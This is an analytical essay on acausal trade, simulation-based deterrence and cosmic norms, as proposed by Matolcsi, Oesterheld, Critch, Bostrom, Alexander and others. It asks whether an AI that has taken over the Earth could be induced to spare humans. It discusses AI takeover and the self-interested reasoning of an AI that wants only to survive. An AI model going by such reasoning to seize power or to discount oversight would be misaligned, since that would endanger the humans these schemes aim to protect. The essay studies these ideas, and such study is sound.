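An AI that wants paperclips in the outside world cares only about which policy leads to the most of them in total, as in Matolcsi's calculation about planets. EGBERT's trillion-to-one advantage over the original TOM would therefore not by itself sway such an AI.

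The other kind of AI wants the average experience of its copies to be good, so the number of copies matters a lot. Suppose its experience is worth 100 units if it takes over the world and 99 if it also spares the humans. Simulators then create 999 copies, and give 10 units to each copy that spares its humans and 1 unit to each copy that doesn't.

| What happens | Average over all copies | Total over all copies |
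|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs any copies | 100 | 100 |
| Simulators run 999 copies, and the AI spares humans | 10.1 | 10,089 |
| Simulators run 999 copies, and the AI refuses | 1.1 | 1,099 |

Once the copies exist, sparing the humans raises the average from 1.1 to 10.1. But the average would have been 100 if the simulators had left the AI alone, so they are offering relief from a problem they created. Soares therefore counts the offer as a threat, however friendly it sounds. If the simulators expected the AI to refuse, they would have no reason to create the copies, so he expects a sensible AI to ignore the offer.

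The last column shows that this depends on averaging. If the AI wanted the largest total of good experience, it would welcome the copies even if it refused to cooperate, and the offer would no longer be a threat. Soares's dilemma therefore leaves out a third kind of AI. Such an AI would be easy to exploit, though. Greenblatt agreed that a resource-seeking AI would be rather insane to let simulations sway it in this way, and warned that an AI that did might lose everything it had to whoever ran the simulations.

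### Should you refuse threats?

The general argument for refusing threats is that blackmailers choose their victims. Suppose a blackmailer gains 10 units if you give in and loses 2 by punishing you if you don't. If it thinks you will give in with probability a, its expected gain from making the threat is 10a − 2(1 − a), which is positive only if a is above 1/6. So if you reliably refuse, a blackmailer that can predict your refusal will leave you alone.

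Some blackmailers may threaten you anyway, because they predict badly or enjoy punishing people. Suppose you lose 10 units by giving in and 50 by being punished. Refusing is then the better policy if you are threatened less than one-fifth as often as someone who always gives in. Blackmail is especially hard for a distant agent, because it has to predict both that you will think of its threat and that you will then give in.

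A causal decision theorist rejects this reasoning. Once a threat is made and certain to be carried out, paying loses 10 units and refusing loses 50, and she can no longer affect whether the blackmailer chose her, so she pays. Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the first AI to take over would reason this way, since he believed many humans do. The LessWrong user habryka disagreed, arguing that people's natural responses to threats show they don't follow causal decision theory. He also expected that a young superintelligence would retaliate for being fooled once it matured. Neither had evidence about how such an AI would reason, and an AI trained to imitate people might inherit either response.

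Even people who agree about refusing threats may disagree about which offers count as threats. The usual test is whether the target would have been better off if the other side had never considered her. Matolcsi tries to pass this test by making sure that every AI he creates is better off for having existed. But in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he considers an AI that only wants to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human aims, but give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed people. Even a 25% chance is a gain over never existing, but it looks like a punishment compared with what the AI could have had.

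In his post on tradable goals, Armstrong shows that some agents are much harder to extort than others. He says a utility function has a "negative side" if someone far away can make things worse by its standards. An agent that wants more staples in the universe has little to fear from a distant blackmailer, because the worst the blackmailer can do is make none. But an agent that wants less suffering can be threatened with more of it. Humans are therefore more vulnerable to acausal blackmail than most paperclip maximisers would be, although any agent can end up with a bad deal.

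A policy of ignoring threats would simplify TOM's sum over all its possible simulators, because TOM could drop every agent that merely threatens to punish it. But agents that offer genuine rewards, including EGBERT and EGBERT-2, would remain, and TOM would still have no way to tell which of them had more weight.

### Paying after the ride

Refusing a threat that someone has already made means accepting a loss for the sake of a policy. Acausal trade can require the same thing, because an agent may have to give something up after learning that doing so can't help it. Anthony DiGiovanni and Wei Dai disagreed about whether this makes sense. Their exchange began when Dai doubted that anyone's future self would honour a promise to pay for simulations. DiGiovanni shared the doubt but was surprised to hear it from Dai. Under Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that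 looked best before it learned which situation it was in, even when it would now prefer to do something else.

Dai replied that he no longer fully endorsed the theory. He still thought it better than any other specific approach he knew, but it had many open problems and someone might eventually replace it. If he followed it in the future, it would be because he thought it right at the time, not because he had committed to it earlier. Dai was even more opposed to building the theory into AIs, which might never stop using it.

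DiGiovanni said he intrinsically cares only about the real world. He was unconvinced by the arguments for the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists as a world. As he understood it, the usual reason for acting as if you cared about worlds that don't exist is that a rational agent's choices should be consistent over time. He saw no independent reason to accept that requirement, and thought it would be a mistake to pretend to have different preferences.

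Dai found the resulting inconsistency puzzling. If there is only one real world and you care only about that world, your later self knows more than you do about which world it is. It should therefore be in a better position to choose, and it is unclear why you would ever want to restrict its choices. Dai thought the conflict would make more sense if all the mathematical worlds existed and you came to care only about the ones you might still be in, because your earlier and later selves would then have different values. But he found it counterintuitive that an altruist would care about people in this way.

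DiGiovanni answered with a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him from a cash machine when you arrive. Suppose the ride is worth $1,000,000 to you, the fare is $1,000, and he predicts correctly 99% of the time. You can expect about $989,000 if you are someone who would pay, and $10,000 if you aren't. So in the desert you would like to bind yourself to pay. At the cash machine you have already had the ride, and paying only makes you $1,000 poorer. DiGiovanni said that the two selves have different incentives because they know different things, and he didn't find that counterintuitive.

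His answer explains the conflict without supposing that anyone's values have changed. In the desert, binding yourself can affect what the driver does, and in town it can't. The later self knows more, but it has lost the opportunity that made the commitment valuable. So you can want to bind your later self without caring about worlds that don't exist. It doesn't follow that you should refuse to pay, which is the question in dispute over updateless decision theory.

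DiGiovanni's position rules out paying for the sake of a situation that you know never occurred. It still allows caring about distant agents, since a galaxy beyond the reach of light is as real as the Earth. For example, a species in Greenblatt's insurance agreement might discover that it was always going to keep control of its AI. On DiGiovanni's view, the fact that it would have wanted insurance before it found out gives it no reason to pay. But if the species that lost control are real, it could still pay to save them because it cares about them.

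## Do arguments from the whole population of agents avoid the objection?

Armstrong's traders gain little because they have to guess at their partners one by one. Several writers instead consider the whole population of distant agents and ask how you should act given what that population is like. You then don't have to single out a particular agent such as EGBERT, but you do need to know how common different goals are and whether other agents' choices are correlated with yours.

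### Cooperating with people who think alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a game for twenty players who can't communicate. In one version, a player who answers C gives each of the others $2, and a player who answers D gives herself $5. Answering D always leaves her $5 better off, but each player gets only $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, and he called this superrationality. When he tried a similar game on his friends, fourteen of the twenty defected.

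As in the two-player dilemma, the players needn't be perfectly alike, and a weaker correlation is enough when there are more players. Suppose that cooperating would raise your estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by δ. You would then lose $5 but expect 38δ dollars more from the others, so you should cooperate if δ is above about 13%. With a million other players, δ would only have to be above 0.00025%.

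*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of civilisations, some of their inhabitants probably think about such problems much as you do but want different things. Your decision to take their values into account is evidence that they will take yours into account. Theorists now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It requires a decision theory that treats such evidence as a reason to act, but it doesn't require anyone to run copies of you or reward you, and you don't have to identify a particular partner.

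A critic might propose an EGBERT-2 here too, in the form of distant agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do. Oesterheld replies that in a large population, agents' choices can't be strongly opposed on average. Score each of n agents' choices as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Each choice then has a variance of at most 1/4. Let c be the average covariance between two agents' choices, which measures how they vary together. The variance of the total is at most n/4 + n(n − 1)c, and a variance can't be negative, so c can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)). With 1,001 agents the lower limit is −1/4,000, while the upper limit is 1/4. This limit still allows the population to split evenly into two camps that always disagree, so half the agents could do the opposite of what you do. But you would then learn nothing from your choice about how many agents cooperate in total, whereas with strong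 positive correlations you would learn a great deal. Oesterheld suggests that this may be a reason to act as if positive correlations dominate. He adds that the argument fails if you have reason to think your own choices are unusually opposed to other agents', and he isn't sure that it works at all.

### Three civilisations with different values

Suppose three civilisations live in separate parts of the universe. One wants less suffering, one wants more art and one wants more knowledge, wherever these occur. Each has time for one project. The table gives invented numbers for how many units each could produce.

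| What the civilisation wants | Relief of suffering | Art | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less suffering | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Art | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 2 | 1 |

If each of the three civilisations pursues only its own goal, it gets 1 unit of what it wants. Oesterheld recommends that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. With equal weights, the civilisation that wants less suffering makes art, the one that wants art produces knowledge, and the one that wants knowledge relieves suffering. Each then gets 6 units. No civilisation gets help from the one it helped, which is why Oesterheld says this kind of cooperation doesn't need reciprocity.

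A rough idea of the population may be enough. Suppose the civilisation that wants less suffering weights each goal by the share of civilisations that hold it. Let a be the share that want art, and suppose the rest are split evenly between the other two goals. The art project then scores 6a, the knowledge project 1 − a and the relief project (1 − a)/2, so art scores highest if a is above one in seven. But if the civilisation chooses art and nobody elsewhere wants it, the effort is wasted and the civilisation will never find out.

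Choosing the weights is harder than it was in the example. Multiplying someone's utility function by 100 doesn't change what she would choose, but it makes her dominate the sum. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 would give everyone the same scale, but Oesterheld objects that some agents would then do better without a deal. A millionaire who gave a beggar's goals the same weight as her own might spend half her fortune on them and get little back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though he hasn't settled how to measure it.

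Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) formally models the situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma in which agents can neither communicate nor enforce an agreement. It also discusses the Nash bargaining solution, including for players who have incomplete information about one another. The basic version of this solution selects the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains. Rescaling one player's utility function multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome is selected. In the example, each civilisation gains 5 units by cooperating, for a product of 125, and no other arrangement gives a larger product.

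### What do the others want?

Oesterheld claims only that we can get weak evidence about distant agents' values, mainly by studying how biological and cultural evolution produce values. If those values form small, separate clusters, a guess that narrowly misses a cluster helps nobody, but if they fill a compact region, a near miss still helps some other agent. He thinks the gaps between human value systems are partly accidents of history. For example, if history had gone differently, the Bible might have included a command to fast during Ramadan.

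He also answers the objection that we can never be certain enough of any other value system to act on it. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, and people on Earth disagree widely, so we have no reason to assume that ours are the most common. This is a good reply to people who serve only their own values because they are ignorant of others, since they are privileging a hypothesis too. But it doesn't establish which other values to serve. People on Earth share one planet and one evolutionary history, so their disagreements may reveal little about how values vary between planets.

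The relevant population also includes only agents whose choices are correlated with ours, not everyone with values. Oesterheld suspects that even most humans don't reason this way, and it's unclear whether many AIs do. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published his paper, lists work on whether our choices are analogous to AIs' choices and whether we can benefit distant AIs' values. CLR's *Overview* says the subject isn't currently one of its research priorities.

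Two agents may have nothing to trade, even if their goals are fully known. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples, in separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel. Each ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton they can't use for their own, so neither gains by cooperating. Where two groups of similar size want opposite things, he suggests that neither should put any resources into the dispute. Treutlein notes that something similar applies to people who campaign for their own moral views, since their campaigning is evidence that distant agents are campaigning for other views.

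Some of Oesterheld's advice depends less on knowing what distant agents want. He recommends encouraging cooperation and moral reflection on Earth, and making sure that future AIs, which could learn more about distant agents' values, reason well about cooperating with those agents. This advice postpones the question of what the agents want.

### Can a norm support itself?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks people worry too much about bargains with single distant agents, such as Roko's basilisk. He would rather ask which norms civilisations in general would find agreeable, an approach he calls "acausal normalcy". He thinks it would be silly to produce paperclips for distant agents, because other concepts are about as simple and far more widely valued.

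Critch also rejects the usual story in which one civilisation simulates another that is simulating it, and so on without end. He thinks agents could reach agreement more cheaply by writing proofs about each other, using a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose the agents are built so that one can prove □(□x → x) → x. In words, they all keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would guarantee x. The lemma then establishes x:

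1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well.
2. So if x is provable, "□x → x" is provable too.
3. By the assumption about the agents, x then follows. This proves □x → x.
4. Since we have proved □x → x, we also have □(□x → x).
5. By the same assumption, x is true.

The proof is short and avoids the endless regress, but x could stand for almost anything. If the agents had the same disposition towards making paperclips, the proof would show that they all make paperclips. Payor's lemma explains how a norm can sustain itself among agents who are ready to reason about it in this way, but not which norm they would choose.

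Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting one means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. He thinks most people see that asking before entering someone's home matters more than keeping up with fashion, and he expects aliens to accept that they should get our consent before visiting. He leaves the full argument for later.

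One reason to expect boundaries to matter widely is that anything that persists has to keep itself distinct from its surroundings. However, an agent can want others to respect its boundary without wanting to respect theirs. An AI expanding through its galaxy would want its rivals to stay out of its territory but might be willing to enter theirs. One commenter argued that a being that knew it was the most powerful of all would probably have no interest in cooperating, although real beings may be unsure of their rank. So to infer the norm of respecting boundaries, you have to know how power is distributed as well as how common boundaries are.

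Critch also responds to the worry that distant agents might have agreed on a norm requiring species like ours to give up their survival. He argues that most species that exist want to exist, so they wouldn't accept such a norm. But a population of paperclip maximisers could want to exist without objecting to our extinction.

### Schelling goodness

In 2026 Critch developed the idea under the name "Schelling goodness". Roughly, this is the answer to a moral question that members of a population would converge on if each were trying to match the rest. The population could be a family, a country or every civilisation in the cosmos. He thinks norms that work at many scales have a good chance of working at the largest. He pictures humanity as a tree in which each group contains about a hundred smaller ones, so that five steps cover ten billion people. But all these groups are human, so a norm's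 success among them is weaker evidence about a mostly alien population.

In the comments, habryka asked why he should follow such norms instead of his own considered morality. Critch answered that he wanted people to give the norms some weight, not let them decide everything, because they might matter if we met another civilisation or if someone outside our world could shut it down.

That possibility led to a dispute about simulators. Critch thinks we are more likely to be in a "vivarium", a world that someone made for new forms of life, than in a simulation of a world that exists elsewhere. The difference matters because someone in a simulation might help its makers most by behaving as if she weren't in one, while someone in a vivarium might look for instructions. Critch argued that many more vivariums than simulations are possible, but that doesn't mean more of them get made. Another commenter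 objected that civilisations have a stronger reason to simulate laws of physics that they expect to hold somewhere. Critch replied that many things exist without anyone having had a reason to make them, which is true but doesn't show that vivariums are common.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that there is probably already a "cosmic host", made up of beings much more powerful than us whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of simulators, advanced civilisations, AIs or a god. Like the claim that some superintelligence exists, this claim doesn't require anyone to pick a particular candidate.

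Bostrom thinks we would have moral and practical reasons to respect the host's norms, much as a guest has reason to follow house rules that seem odd to her. But a host might exist without common norms. He suggests that such norms might arise because advanced societies converge on similar values, or because agents with different values coordinate by modelling each other. He also allows that the host's members might be in conflict.

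He writes that without any message from the host, we may be able to learn its moral views only by thinking about morality ourselves. He recommends imagining how a problem would look to observers from other cultures or with different evolutionary origins. He also asks why our species should be better at finding moral truths than a typical member of the host, and this question is a reason not to assume that the host's norms are the same as ours.

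In Bostrom's discussion of AI, the host's preferences depend heavily on who its members are. Suppose most of them are AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals, and that such failures generally produce the same goal. They might then prefer us to fail too, because our failure would add another AI like them. If failures instead produce competing goals that always call for more resources, the host might prefer us to succeed. Bostrom thinks human values are easier to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Nobody knows which of these populations is more likely, so we can't tell whether the host would prefer us to succeed or fail. Bostrom also says we would be on "very shaky ground" if we assumed that any AI we built would simply resemble the host's existing members.

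### One pact for all superintelligences

In a 2018 speculation on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tries to derive a single set of values for everyone. He imagines two AIs that meet in space, one wanting paperclips and the other thumbtacks. If both expect the first to win a war with probability 60%, they can avoid fighting by rewriting themselves to want a 60–40 mixture. Superintelligences in different universes can't meet, but he suggests that each could calculate the likely distribution of the others and adopt an average of all their values.

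Alexander claims that joining this pact would always be better than staying out, so every sane superintelligence would join. The strong might also give the weak extra weight, because they would have wanted this if they were weak themselves. The pact would then maximise its members' total utility, which he identifies with the utilitarian moral law. People who behaved well might count as provisional members and receive a simulated afterlife.

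Joining isn't always better. Suppose one superintelligence has 91% of all resources and nine others have 1% each. If the pact gave them all equal shares, the strongest would keep only 10%, and joining would benefit it only if trade made resources more than nine times as productive for its goals. Weights based on power would avoid this loss, but the pact would then serve mainly the strongest member's values. A superintelligence that already knows it is strong will give weaker members extra weight only if it accepts the kind of reasoning that DiGiovanni rejects.

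The pact would also protect non-members only if enough members cared about them. Oesterheld points out that superrational cooperation gives no reason to help those who don't reason superrationally, including young children, animals and most philosophers. The average also depends on how common an AI thinks each set of values is. An AI that thought half of all superintelligences wanted paperclips would adopt different values from one that thought a tenth did.

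Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, questions whether superintelligences could make the pact. He argues that a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, because it would be exactly like one. Since real universes can't communicate, he concludes that an AI couldn't observe its own simulation. But a simulation can be exactly like a real universe without being cut off from the AI running it, because the AI can read its own computers' memory however realistic the simulated world is.

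Heinen's objection that simulations would be imperfect is better. Heinen argues that small errors would grow until the simulated universe no longer matched the real one, without the AI being able to notice. A simple AI also couldn't keep up with a more complex one. To prevent this, the AIs would have to agree to limit their complexity, but they could only do that through the trade that the limit is supposed to make possible. These problems would defeat a plan to follow another AI's decisions step by step. Alexander's pact requires only a likely distribution, just as one can know a region's climate without predicting its weather. But an AI that couldn't model the more complex superintelligences might leave them out of its average, and more sampling wouldn't correct that.

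Heinen's last objection is that Alexander assumes everything is mathematical, including consciousness, which nobody understands. This objection is a problem for the simulated afterlife but less of one for the pact, because AIs might predict each other's choices without knowing whether any of them is conscious.

### Humans, octopuses or rocks?

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post from April 2025, revisits Alexander's idea of a reward for good behaviour. It suggests that humans could one day simulate agents who wrongly believe that nothing can challenge their power. The simulators would edit the agents' understanding of mathematics to keep them from working out the truth. Agents who treated weaker beings kindly would receive resources outside the simulation. An AI that had taken over the Earth couldn't rule out that it was in such a test, and might spend 0.0000001% of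 its universe on kindness as a precaution.

Matolcsi asked how the AI would know whom to be kind to. It might choose humans, but might equally choose octopuses, or even rocks, in case its simulators were crystal people who hate to see rocks broken. He also asked why it should preserve existing agents rather than create new ones. He conceded that all proposals of this kind, including his own, have this problem to some extent.

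The author replied that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents. The author put the number of stars within its reach at about 10^22, so the suggested fraction is ten trillion stars, or a million for each of ten million species. The plan would go wrong if beings who wanted humans to suffer outweighed those who didn't, but the author thought convergent evolution made such beings unlikely. This is a reasonable answer for humans and octopuses, because protecting one doesn't require harming the other.

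Matolcsi answered that the stars would run out if the AI took a broader view of what counts as an "agent" or "existing". If the beings it might have to help differ in 44 yes-or-no features, there are about 17.6 trillion kinds, and less than one star for each. He accepted that "be kind to existing agents" has a fairly short description, which might put it among an AI's first guesses. But an AI that suspects someone has tampered with its grasp of logic can't rely on description length, and its simulators needn't have evolved. He thought such trades were worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work at all.

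He would begin with a much smaller population, the humans and AIs that win in branches of the quantum multiverse that separated after the release of ChatGPT. Those winners share almost all their history, so they can estimate one another's values. After making a deal, they could look for partners in branches that separated earlier, and then in stranger worlds. He expects each extension to be harder because the potential partners' values would be more alien.

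### Are the shared norms just our own?

Human values are some evidence about what other civilisations value. Finding a norm in one civilisation makes it more likely that the next has it, unless you were already certain how common the norm was. We therefore have more initial reason to expect distant agents to value consent than to expect them to want paperclips.

But the evidence concerns evolved species. If most of the power in the universe belongs to AIs whose goals differ from their makers', this evidence may tell us little about the norms that matter. Writers also choose which human norms to extend to the rest of the universe. Critch mentions nonviolence, honesty, charity and mercy. Oesterheld, discussing how evolution produces values, observes that holding grudges is useful to social animals that can remember offenders. By that reasoning, a taste for revenge should be widespread too,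 but Critch doesn't mention it.

We can test such a list by imagining that another species wrote it. Intelligent ants might conclude that sacrificing individuals for the nest was a cosmic norm, and could cite their own civilisation as evidence just as we cite ours. An argument that works equally well for them and for us can't show that our norms are the shared ones. Critch's case for boundaries does better on this test because it starts from a feature that almost any lasting agent would have, although Critch still has to explain why strong agents would respect the boundaries of weak ones.

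Someone who would be honest and merciful anyway sacrifices nothing by following these norms, so even a slight reason to think that distant agents favour them would be enough, though it would not change what she does. A norm matters to her decision when following it would require something she would otherwise refuse. For example, Bostrom suggests that humanity may be wrong to insist that its own norms prevail. In such cases she would need much better evidence about the population, but she has at most one planet's history and some guesses about AIs.
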